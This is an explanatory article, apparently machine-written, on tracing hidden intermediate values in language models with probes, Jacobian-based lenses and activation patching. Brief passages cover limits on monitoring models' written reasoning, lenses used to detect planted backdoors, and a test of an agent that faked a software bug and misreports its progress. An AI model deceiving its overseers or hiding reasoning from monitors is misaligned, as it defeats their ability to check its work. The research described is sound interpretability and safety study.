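# Tracing intermediate computed quantities through the layers of deep networks

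## What an intermediate quantity is and what counts as tracing it

Large language models write text one piece at a time, and the choice of a piece often depends on a value that never appears in the text. For example, a model that goes straight from "2 + 3 * 3 =" to "11" does not write down the product, 9. It may have computed 9 inside the network and then added 2, or it may have reached 11 without computing 9. Researchers who trace intermediate quantities try to find out whether a value such as 9 exists inside the model, where it is, and whether the answer depends on it. Their work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal workings.

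In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results in Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. They took 4,401 two-operation arithmetic problems that the model answers correctly and used a tool called a lens to turn its internal activity at each layer into a ranked list of words. In 2,799 of the problems (63.6%), the intermediate result reached the top of the list somewhere between layers 16 and 27, the upper part of the network. This doesn't establish whether the model uses that result to compute its answer, or what happens in the remaining problems.

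### Where a transformer keeps its values

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token occupies a position. At every position the model keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. At the first layer this vector encodes little more than the identity of its token. At the last layer a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and these scores are the model's prediction of the next token. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass.

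Each layer adds two things to the stream. Its attention part fetches information from the current and earlier positions. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms what the position holds, with no view of the neighbours. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at position $t$ on entry to layer $\ell$, the usual design, leaving out some rescaling, is

$$a_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell,1},\dots,h_{\ell,t}), \qquad h_{\ell+1,t} = a_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(a_{\ell,t}).$$

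To compute the sum, then, attention has to bring numbers and operators together at one position before an MLP there can combine them. Consistent with this, *All for One* (2025) locates mental arithmetic at the last token, which receives information from the other tokens. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also found that in Llama, the intermediate result in every case ranked first on the list only after a layer's MLP had run.

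A layer can pass its results to later layers only through the stream. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* infers from this that when a computation spans several layers, its variables should be present in the stream, probably as directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers across the vector, and the model can represent more of some property by adding more of the pattern. *Talking Heads* describes an example in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Layers write into small subspaces of the stream that later layers read, and one three-dimensional subspace encodes the positions of items in a list. When many items crowd that subspace, the model has trouble copying the right one.

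A feature is a direction or unit that stands for one recognisable property. A vector of a few thousand numbers has room for only a few thousand directions at right angles to each other, and a language model seems to need many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use directions that partly overlap, and many features can share the same neurons (the individual numbers in a layer's activity) with little interference because only a few are active on any one input. Take two neurons and three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which lie 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and readings along the other two give −1/2, so a rule that ignores negative readings picks out the right feature. If the first two are both active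 at strength 1, each reads as 1/2, which is detectable but too low. The first neuron takes part in all three features, and when features share neurons like this, the value of a single neuron rarely gives the strength of any one feature.

### What makes a quantity intermediate

Let $x$ be the prompt. A quantity $V = g(x)$ is intermediate, for a given model and a given family of prompts, if the model computes $V$ from the prompt, holds it in a hidden state (the stream at some layer and position), and computes its output from that state in the form

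$$\text{output} = F(V, r(x)),$$

where $r(x)$ is whatever else in the prompt the answer needs. In the example $g$ is the product of the last two numbers, $r(x)$ is the 2, and $F$ is addition. The definition is causal. Had the state held 12 in place of 9, with all else the same, the model would have answered 14.

Other things inside a model can be mistaken for the 9. One is a property of the input, such as the digit 3, which is present from the first layer and needs no computation. Another is an early estimate of the output, such as an 11 that starts to form halfway through the layers. A third is a quantity that only correlates with the 9, such as the rough size of the numbers in the prompt, which rises with both the product and the answer. The model may represent this size without using it to compute either. A few prompts can distinguish these from the product. "2 + 3 * 3" and "5 + 1 * 9"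 have the same product but different answers, factors and first numbers, while "5 + 2 * 3" has the same answer as the first prompt but a different product. A signal that is the same for the first two prompts and different for the third behaves like the product.

Real datasets are seldom this clean. The Llama arithmetic problems used numbers from 1 to 9, so some multiply or divide by 1, and their "middle result" is a digit copied from the prompt. Some of the 63.6% may be such cases.

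A correct answer also does not show that the intermediate quantity exists in the model. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes models that treat every arithmetic operation as if order did not matter. This approach gives correct answers on problems with a fixed template but fails when the premises come in random order.

### Three tests

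The reading test checks whether a fixed procedure can recover $V$ from the hidden state on prompts that were not used to build the procedure. The procedure is usually a lens or a small classifier trained to recover $V$, called a probe.

The intervention test changes the value in the hidden state and checks the output against a specific prediction. The prediction has to be specific because almost any damage to a network alters its answer. Replacing 9 with 12, for example, should produce exactly 14. A common technique is patching, which copies in a hidden state from another run. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, gives an example with words instead of numbers. The prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, yet a lens shows it in the middle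 layers, and replacing its direction with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across a set of such prompts, swapping the middle term took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers directly. This is evidence against the explanation that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the answer 8 and that the swap works by changing that part, because both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

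To pass the component test, a result must identify which parts of the network write $V$ and which later parts read it. One way to find them is with an attribution graph, which maps how features contribute to one another on a single prompt. The Llama result passes only partially at best, because it identifies the kind of component that writes the middle value but not the components that read it.

A value can pass the reading test and fail the intervention test. Suppose a small network receives two digits, $a$ and $b$, and outputs whether their sum is even. At some layer its hidden state is $(a, b, p, q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one. The later layers depend only on $p$ and $q$, and output "even" if they match. A probe that adds the first two entries recovers $a + b$ on every input. For the digits 3 and 5, it outputs 8. If we raise the first entry from 3 to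 4 and leave the others alone, the probe outputs 9. A network that relied on the sum would switch to "odd", but this one still outputs "even", so the probe, rather than the network, is computing the sum. Flipping $p$ does change the network's answer.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found the same thing in networks they trained themselves. The task is to find the digit at position $D$ of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The textbook formula is $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$; for 255 in base 16, position 1, it gives 15. Three 10-layer transformers averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base they had not seen in training. At the token for $D$, linear probes recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 (a perfect fit) and the quotient $N/B^D$ with 0.96. A direct regression on the three input numbers reached only 0.50 for the quotient, so the probes were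 not just picking up simple correlations with the input. These results suggest that the networks follow the formula.

Two further results count against it. Some of the values were nearly as readable in the same networks before any training. Darade and Thorat also replaced the signal that the output positions receive from the $D$ position with the corresponding signal from a second prompt. The answer switched to that of the second prompt in 99.84% of cases when the two prompts differed only in $D$, but never changed when they differed only in $N$ or only in $B$. A quotient depends on all three numbers, so this signal cannot be a quotient. They note that they did not analyze the calculation at the output positions, where something like the textbook method may still happen.

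A failed intervention also needs careful interpretation, because it tests only one representation in one task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a model reads a passage in Spanish, and the lens picks out "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task is. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden state changes the model's answer to a question about a famous author in the passage's language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task is to continue the passage, the same swap has no effect, and the model still writes fluent Spanish. It could hardly do this without some representation of the language, so it presumably uses another one that the edit did not change.

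### Why the number of layers limits the number of steps

Within a forward pass, each component reads the residual stream as earlier components have left it, so a step that needs another step's result must happen in a later component. This holds even if the two steps happen at different positions, because attention in a layer reads the other positions only as they were on entry to that layer.

The order in which a model computes intermediate values is sometimes visible across its layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tracks 21, 42 and 49 through the layers of Claude Opus 4.5 as it correctly answers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The three values first rise together in the lens's ranking. They separate from about 71 percent of the way through the layers, where 21 takes first place. 42 follows about eight percentage points later, and 49 reaches first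 place only in the final layers. Because the values initially rise together, the lens reading is ambiguous on its own, but patching experiments showed that the same depths matter for the answer.

A transformer can, however, use fewer layers than there are steps. Suppose each item in a list points to another, and the task is to follow $k$ pointers. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that a transformer can learn to do this by doubling. The first layer finds where each pointer leads. The second joins pairs of single hops into two-hop jumps for every item at once, the third joins pairs of those jumps, and so on, so layer $\ell$ covers $2^{\ell-1}$ hops and eight hops take four layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) likewise derives that look-ahead grows exponentially with the number of layers.

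Doubling still needs more layers as the chain grows, and for some kinds of chain no fixed number of layers should be enough. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) gives an example with five entities and relations that permute them, though the argument assumes an unproved conjecture from complexity theory. It is unsettled how many layers such tasks need in general. The known proofs either restrict what attention may do or use a harder task. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) uses a harder task, a chain of functions that each take an extra argument besides the previous result.

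For whole models, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable token and the next. Their upper bounds run from 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model they analysed, with 1 billion parameters, to 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. These are ceilings on serial computation and should not be taken for counts of reasoning steps, since much of the total is the adding-up inside matrix multiplications. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a closely related measure,

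$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right),$$

with $L$ layers, a stream of width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens. Doubling the width adds only four operations per layer, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Among open models this depth has grown slowly in recent years.

A model can get around the ceiling by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, in a standard transformer, this is the only way for information from late layers to reach early ones. People can read the tokens, but a token carries far less information than a hidden state. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at about 41,000.

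Much of the reason for tracing hidden steps is that AI companies check on their models partly by reading the written reasoning, which leaves out steps taken inside a forward pass. If a model writes none of the steps behind a multi-step answer, researchers can look for them only in its hidden states. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reported in September that OpenAI had built part of Astra as a looped transformer, which sends its hidden state through the same block of layers several times with no text in between. Looping multiplies the available depth by the number of passes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping so that the reasoning would stay legible. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's written reasoning is nonetheless substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models.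 They say the cause is unclear but that greater depth may contribute. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that the gap between what models can do and how well people understand their workings may widen as models grow.

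## Reading values out of hidden states with probes and lenses

The most direct way to look for a value in a hidden state is to train a probe for it. Take the product in prompts such as "2 + 3 * 3 =". To find out whether layer 15 of a model holds it, a researcher runs several thousand such prompts through the model, saves the stream $h$ at the last token of each, and labels every saved vector with the correct product. A linear probe gives each possible product $c$ a score

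$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

and predicts the product with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's own numbers, $w_c$ and $b_c$, and leaves the model alone. The result that counts is accuracy on prompts the probe never saw in training.

Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. At the first layer, the stream at the last token encodes little more than "=", so accuracy should be near guessing. If accuracy climbs to 95 percent by layer 18, a linear probe can read the product, or something correlated with it, by that depth. If accuracy later drops, the model may have overwritten the product, or it may now store the product in a form a linear probe can't read.

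High accuracy may only mean that the probe did the arithmetic itself, as in the even-or-odd network of the previous section. A probe on a real model can do this far more easily because it has thousands of numbers to combine. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called the control task. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in training would lead the model to represent a random label, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The gap between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the random ones is therefore more informative than accuracy alone. For the arithmetic prompts, a researcher could assign a random label to each pair of factors. A probe that learns those labels as easily as it learns the products is probably reading the factors and using a memorised answer for each pair.

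Control tasks are less useful for detecting probes that rely on a correlate of the target quantity. The rough size of the numbers in a prompt predicts their product but not a random label, so a probe that relies on size passes the control. Ruling this out requires prompts in which size doesn't predict the product, like those in the previous section. Each probe also covers only one quantity, which researchers have to think of in advance.

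### Lenses before 2026

A lens uses the model's own vocabulary in place of labels, so nobody has to guess beforehand what a hidden state contains. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, takes the stream from the middle of the network and applies the model's last step to it:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, the fixed matrix that scores every token, norm is the rescaling that comes before it, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The lens skips all the remaining layers. That works if the middle layers already store "spider" along the direction that makes the model write "spider" at the end, but they don't have to. Suppose a stream has two numbers, and the final step decodes $(1,0)$ as "spider" and $(0,1)$ as "ant". If later layers swap the two entries, a middle layer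 could store "spider" as $(0,1)$, which the logit lens would decode as "ant".

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) recounts that in 2023 Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens unreliable in early layers and useless on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens first applies a map $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, with a separate $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer, trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction.

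The tuned lens is trained to match the final prediction, which is the wrong goal for finding intermediate values. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tried it on a question whose middle step is Mars and whose answer is "red". From 38 percent of the way through the network onward, the lens ranked "red" first, and "Mars" appeared only further down the list. In roughly the first third of the network, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt.

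Patchscopes, introduced in 2024, use the model itself to interpret a hidden state. A researcher copies the state into a placeholder in a separate prompt, such as one that repeats a few words and ends with the placeholder, and uses the model's continuation as the readout, which can be several words long. But the copied state passes through more layers before the model produces the output, and those layers can compute things the original state didn't contain, so the objection to probes applies here too.

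### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It is based on how a small shift in the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final stream. The final stream changes at position $t$ and at later positions, because attention carries the shift forward. If the shift is small enough, the change is proportional to it, and the Jacobian $\partial h_{\text{final},t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$, a matrix of derivatives, gives the proportions.

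The Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a direction's general effect with the use that this prompt makes of it. The spider direction might raise "eight" in a question about legs and "silk" in a question about webs. Averaging over many prompts dilutes these particular effects and keeps what they share, such as a tendency to make the model bring up spiders sooner or later. The lens matrix for layer $\ell$ is therefore

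$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average runs over source positions $t$, over the same and later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text like the model's training data. To read a hidden state, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

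In the two-number example, $J_\ell$ is the matrix that swaps the entries. It sends $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, and the readout is correctly "spider". If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

Fitting the lens takes more computation than using it. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that fitting requires, for each prompt, one forward pass and then one backward pass for every dimension of the stream. Once the lens is fitted, each reading takes a single matrix multiplication.

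To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six families of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. In one family the concept is the correct spelling of a misspelled word, and in another it is the rhyme that will complete a couplet. They counted a concept as recovered if it ranked among the top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results for different values of $k$ into a score that equals 1 when the concept always ranks first. The J-lens scored highest on all six families. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and substantial on the rest. A J-lens fitted on as few as ten sequences beat both older lenses.

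Results on other models are mixed. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports the same ordering on all six families for Pythia, an open transformer. It also covers Mamba-2, which carries a recurrent state from token to token instead of using attention. On multi-hop prompts, a Jacobian lens fitted to that state scored 0.557, versus 0.441 for the tuned lens and 0.379 for the logit lens on the residual stream. Scrambling the state's coordinates cut the score to 0.021. But on Nemotron, the J-lens beat the logit lens on only one family.

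*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, even with 150 sequences instead of the initial 30. One of the measures, the rank of the correct answer, is a poor test because the J-lens is also bad at predicting the next token in Claude. But the J-lens also performed worse on the measure that should, in theory, favour it. Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied large production models and don't know how good the equivalent structure is in small ones.

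### J-space

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions in the stream, so unrestricted weighted sums of these vectors can typically reach any point. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of points that can be reached by summing $k$ J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where $k$ is usually at most 25.

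The previous section's example of three directions spaced 120 degrees apart shows why the limit on $k$ matters. The J-space they define is three rays from the origin when $k = 1$, but the whole plane when $k = 2$.

The J-space component of a hidden state is the nearest point in J-space, which a search algorithm finds approximately. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors are active above chance at a typical position. Together they explain at most 10 percent of the residual stream's variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Much of what lies outside J-space is syntax and other bookkeeping.

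A component that holds little of the variance can still have a large effect. In one experiment, the model is told to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept, without using the lens, from the model's state after "Tell me about" and the concept's name. They then split the vector into its J-space component, which held 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping one concept for another along the J-space components brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swaps of the same magnitude along the remainders. The large effect on naming a word is unsurprising, since J-lens vectors are by definition directions that affect which words the model outputs.

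J-space has three limitations. In about the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, either because those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or because the averaged Jacobian is a poor approximation so far from the output. The lens also names only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a concept with no one-token name may not show up at all. Finally, the readout is a flat list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can all rank highly without any indication of how they relate.

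### Swapping one concept for another

J-lens vectors are useful for editing hidden states as well as reading them, which Barez and colleagues count as a main difference from the older lenses. The usual edit is the coordinate swap. To turn spider into ant, a researcher puts the two J-lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix, $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, and computes $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse. The two entries of $c$ are the amounts of $v_s$ and $v_t$ whose sum comes closest to $h$. The next step exchanges the two amounts, which gives $\sigma(c)$, and writes the change back into the stream:

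$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

The forward pass then continues from the edited state. In most experiments the swap happens at every token position and across a band of layers, so later layers can't easily restore the original.

If $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (5.6, 0.8, 2)$, the pseudoinverse gives coordinates of 5 for spider and 1 for ant. Exchanging them changes $h$ to $(4, 4, 2)$. The third entry stays at 2 because both vectors are zero there. Plain dot products with $h$ would have given 5.6 and 4.0, greatly overstating the ant component, because they don't correct for the overlap between the two vectors.

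If later layers read the France vector as "France", the same swap should work for many questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match China each time. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with the edit at double strength. (On two-hop questions with an unspoken middle step, the rate reached 70 percent.) The swap worked best for countries and badly for number words. It failed most often where the lens had barely detected the original concept. For small numbers, the model may compute outside J-space, or it may use directions that don't line up with the tokens for the numbers.

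### Present but unused, used but invisible

The Spanish passage in the previous section comes from a larger test with eight passages and four kinds of task. In two of the tasks, the model had to give the name of the language or a fact that depends on it. Swapping Spanish for French changed the answers to these on essentially every trial. The word for "hello" went from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro went from the peseta to the franc. The swap had little effect on the other two tasks, which were continuing the passage and detecting whether it switched languages partway through. The model still spotted a French sentence among the Spanish ones after the swap. The language's name was about equally readable in all four tasks, so reading it out would not have been enough to show which tasks depended on it.

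Line length is the opposite case. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages with line breaks at a regular width. When asked to continue the text, the model broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of the width. But the lens showed no numbers at any position in the prompt, and a swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line break. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and the swap changed the answer to "65". Here the lens showed numbers at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter of the count, the model answered "F", and the swap changed the answer to "S". The lens showed numbers at even more positions in this task, although the model never had to output a number. The pattern was the same in eleven passages.

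The paper proposes that values enter J-space when the model has to report them or pass them to whatever operation the prompt requires, while routine processing happens elsewhere. It acknowledges that it can't predict which tasks will need J-space.

One result from another model is hard to reconcile with a simple version of that rule. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an arithmetic task in which Llama-3.1-8B sees a value and either adopts it or doesn't. The experiment swaps parts of the hidden state between a run that adopts the value and one that doesn't. Swapping the J-space component left the adoption rate at 45 to 47 percent. Swapping everything except that component reduced the rate to zero, whether the component had 5 vectors or 200, and so did swapping the whole state. Whatever decides adoption in this task therefore lies outside J-space, even though a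 model can easily express the value in words. An empty J-lens readout is thus weak evidence that a value is absent.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Two successors try to clean up the readouts by estimating the matrix differently. The R-lens, from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, addresses errors that build up as derivatives pass backward through many layers. It borrows rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. One rule treats the rescaling factor in each normalisation as a constant. Another applies where an MLP multiplies two signals, $a$ and $b$. If each signal's credit is its value times the derivative, both get $ab$ and the total is twice the actual output, so the R-lens gives each signal $ab/2$ instead.

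In tests on five families of prompts, the R-lens ranked the intermediate concept in the top ten more often than the J-lens on every model except the smallest of each type. Its lead grew with model size and was greatest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" by layer 2, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. In another prompt, at the token "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th there.

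The models also seem to use the information in these early readings. On 30 two-hop questions, deleting the R-lens direction for the middle term reduced accuracy more than deleting the J-lens or logit-lens direction on nearly every model. With few exceptions, this held when the deletion covered only the first half of the layers. So at least some of the early noise came from the J-lens. The examples don't show multi-step reasoning in the early layers, though, because going from the single word "sushi" to "Japan" takes only one step.

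The same work used probes to estimate how early a lens could be expected to succeed. Each probe learned to tell apart ten items of one kind, such as ten famous athletes, and the first layer where it reached 99 percent accuracy served as a rough limit. The R-lens first succeeded much closer to that layer than the J-lens did. For landmarks, it succeeded at an earlier layer than the probe, which suggests that the limit is loose.

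Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced the J++ lens in October. Some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives, and the J-lens gives every position equal weight. The J++ lens groups the hidden states at each layer into clusters (eight, according to Petrowitsch and colleagues), averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and takes a weighted sum:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}.$$

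Fitting the weights requires questions with a known middle step, such as "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" Clusters with poor readouts get small or negative weights. The lens also uses the R-lens's rules and filters out spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that it recovers intermediate values more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

Some of that gain is expected because the lens was fitted on questions with hidden middle steps, although eight weights per layer leave little room to memorise answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a more informative test on an unrelated task. They planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, in copies of the small model Qwen3.5-4B, then used lenses to read the changes in the model's weights. The J++ lens placed a word naming the hidden behaviour among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, and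 ranked it higher than the J-lens did in 11 of the 12. This shows that the matrix translates internal directions into words well, but is only weak evidence of how well it reads intermediate values.

Each of these comparisons uses its own prompts and models, so the sizes of the gains are hard to compare. An overview of the many logit lens variants, *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark intended for comparing such lenses.

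### When a model writes the description

Natural language autoencoders, which appeared in May 2026, describe a hidden state in prose instead of a ranked list of tokens. One part of the system writes the description, and another part uses only that description to reconstruct the original vector. Training rewards the system for a close match, so leaving out something important should make the vector harder to reconstruct. Prose can also express things a list of tokens can't, for instance that the eight refers to the spider's legs. Gurnee and colleagues consider such methods more expressive than the J-lens but much more compute-intensive, with an added risk that the description includes things the hidden state does not contain.

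If the writer adds a plausible detail and the part that rebuilds the vector ignores it, training doesn't penalize the detail, so it stays in the text. The writer is also a language model with its own knowledge, so it could infer "spider" from a state that encodes only "animal" and "webs". Probes raise the same concern, but the writer can infer far more than an ordinary probe can. A description could also, in principle, omit most of J-space, the part that matters, and still produce a vector close to the original, because J-space holds under a tenth of the variance. A specific claim in such a description therefore needs an intervention test, just as a probe result does.

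### Would any next-token predictor have such directions?

Language models are trained to predict text, so their hidden states are bound to contain directions that make particular words more likely later on. The J-lens is designed to find exactly those directions. On this view, "spider" in a readout shows only that the model might soon mention spiders, and the idea of a workspace adds nothing to that explanation.

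Gurnee and colleagues accept part of this objection, saying that some link between the readouts and the model's output follows from how they built the lens. But the objection explains why the directions exist but not why later layers would compute with them. The spider-to-ant swap changed the answer even though the model never had to write either animal's name.

The tuned lens predicts the next token best through most of the network but recovers the fewest intermediates. In those layers, the J-lens predicts the next token worse than even the logit lens does. On two-hop questions, however, deleting the J-lens direction for the middle term disturbed the output about twice as much as deleting the corresponding direction from either older lens.

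In another experiment they added the "lightning" vector to the user's message. The model wrote "lightning" only when it had to say which thought it had detected. The vector thus behaves more like a stored item that the model can use when needed than like a push towards a word. A defender of the objection could answer that a good predictor would also keep an item available for later mention.

In a broader deletion experiment, researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to write. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. Accuracy on mathematics problems held up far better when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. This is stronger evidence that J-lens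 vectors do more than prepare upcoming words, because otherwise the damage shouldn't depend so much on whether the task has a hidden step.

Theoretical work could still weaken the reply. Yan and colleagues analyse the J-lens as roughly the best linear prediction of the output from the hidden state, which would make it more like the tuned lens than its inventors intend. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) disputes their derivation because the derivation assumes that hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, and in real transformers a few entries are far too large to fit one. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Yan's group also finds that most of what the lens measures comes from short-range effects at a few positions. This finding fits the objection better than it fits the idea of a general store for later use.

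Gurnee and colleagues also used training to test the link between speech and silent reasoning. They took partial records of Claude Haiku 4.5 at work, added a request to reflect, and trained the model to respond with reflections on honesty and similar principles, but never trained it on the tasks. In a test where an agent has faked a software bug and must report on its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, with no request to reflect in the prompt. Deleting the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same deletion had no effect on the model without this training. On a second test, a role-play with a hidden deceptive instruction, the deletion undid only part of the improvement, so the rest must depend on something other than those vectors.

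## Changing hidden states to test what the model uses

The spider-to-ant swap relies on a lens for both directions. Activation patching doesn't need one, because it takes the replacement state from another run of the model. It works even for values with no one-word name, such as a position in the text.

### Copying a state between two runs

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on this prompt and saves its hidden states. The model completes a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", with "Paris". The researcher then reruns the second prompt but replaces one hidden state, such as the residual stream at the landmark's last token in layer 10, with the corresponding saved state, and lets the later layers run. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the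 copied state probably holds information about the landmark that the model uses.

The usual measure $m$ is a difference between two logits, the scores that the model gives to tokens before softmax. Here it is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The recovered share is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{altered}}}.$$

If $m$ is 4 on the clean prompt, −3 on the altered one and 2.25 after the patch, the share is 5.25/7, or 75 percent. Probabilities would be a worse measure because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model may make the two logits equal. That moves $m$ from −3 to 0 and gives a share of 43 percent without any information about Rome. Looking at each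 logit separately reveals the damage.

Copying states from the altered run into the clean one tests which components are necessary for the behaviour, whereas copying clean states into the altered run tests which are sufficient to restore it. Suppose the answer needs two components, A and B. Restoring A alone in the altered run doesn't recover the answer, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A in the clean run breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A recovers the answer, and corrupting A has no effect because B still supplies it.

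What the experiment can find depends on how the prompt is altered. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates information about the landmark. Translating the prompt into Italian locates information about the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates whatever selects the kind of fact to recall. The experiment can't detect anything the two prompts share. For example, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden won't reveal the components that make the answer a country. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that matched prompts are easy to write for tasks with a template, but much harder for natural text or multi-step behaviour.

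### A worked example

Suppose a small network takes three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs $(a+b) \times c$. Its middle layer holds $s = a + b$, $q = \max(a, b)$ and $c$. The later layers multiply $s$ by $c$ and ignore $q$. But $q$ tends to rise with $a+b$, so a probe could still use it to estimate the sum.

| Run | $s$ | $q$ | $c$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
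| Inputs 6, 1, 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 35 |
| 2, 3, 4 with $s$ from the other run | 7 | 3 | 4 | 28 |
| 2, 3, 4 with $q$ from the other run | 5 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 with the whole layer from the other run | 7 | 6 | 5 | 35 |

If the network adds first and multiplies afterwards, replacing the sum should give $7 \times 4 = 28$, and it does. Replacing $q$ does not change the output. Replacing the whole layer gives 35, which only confirms that everything the output needs passes through that layer.

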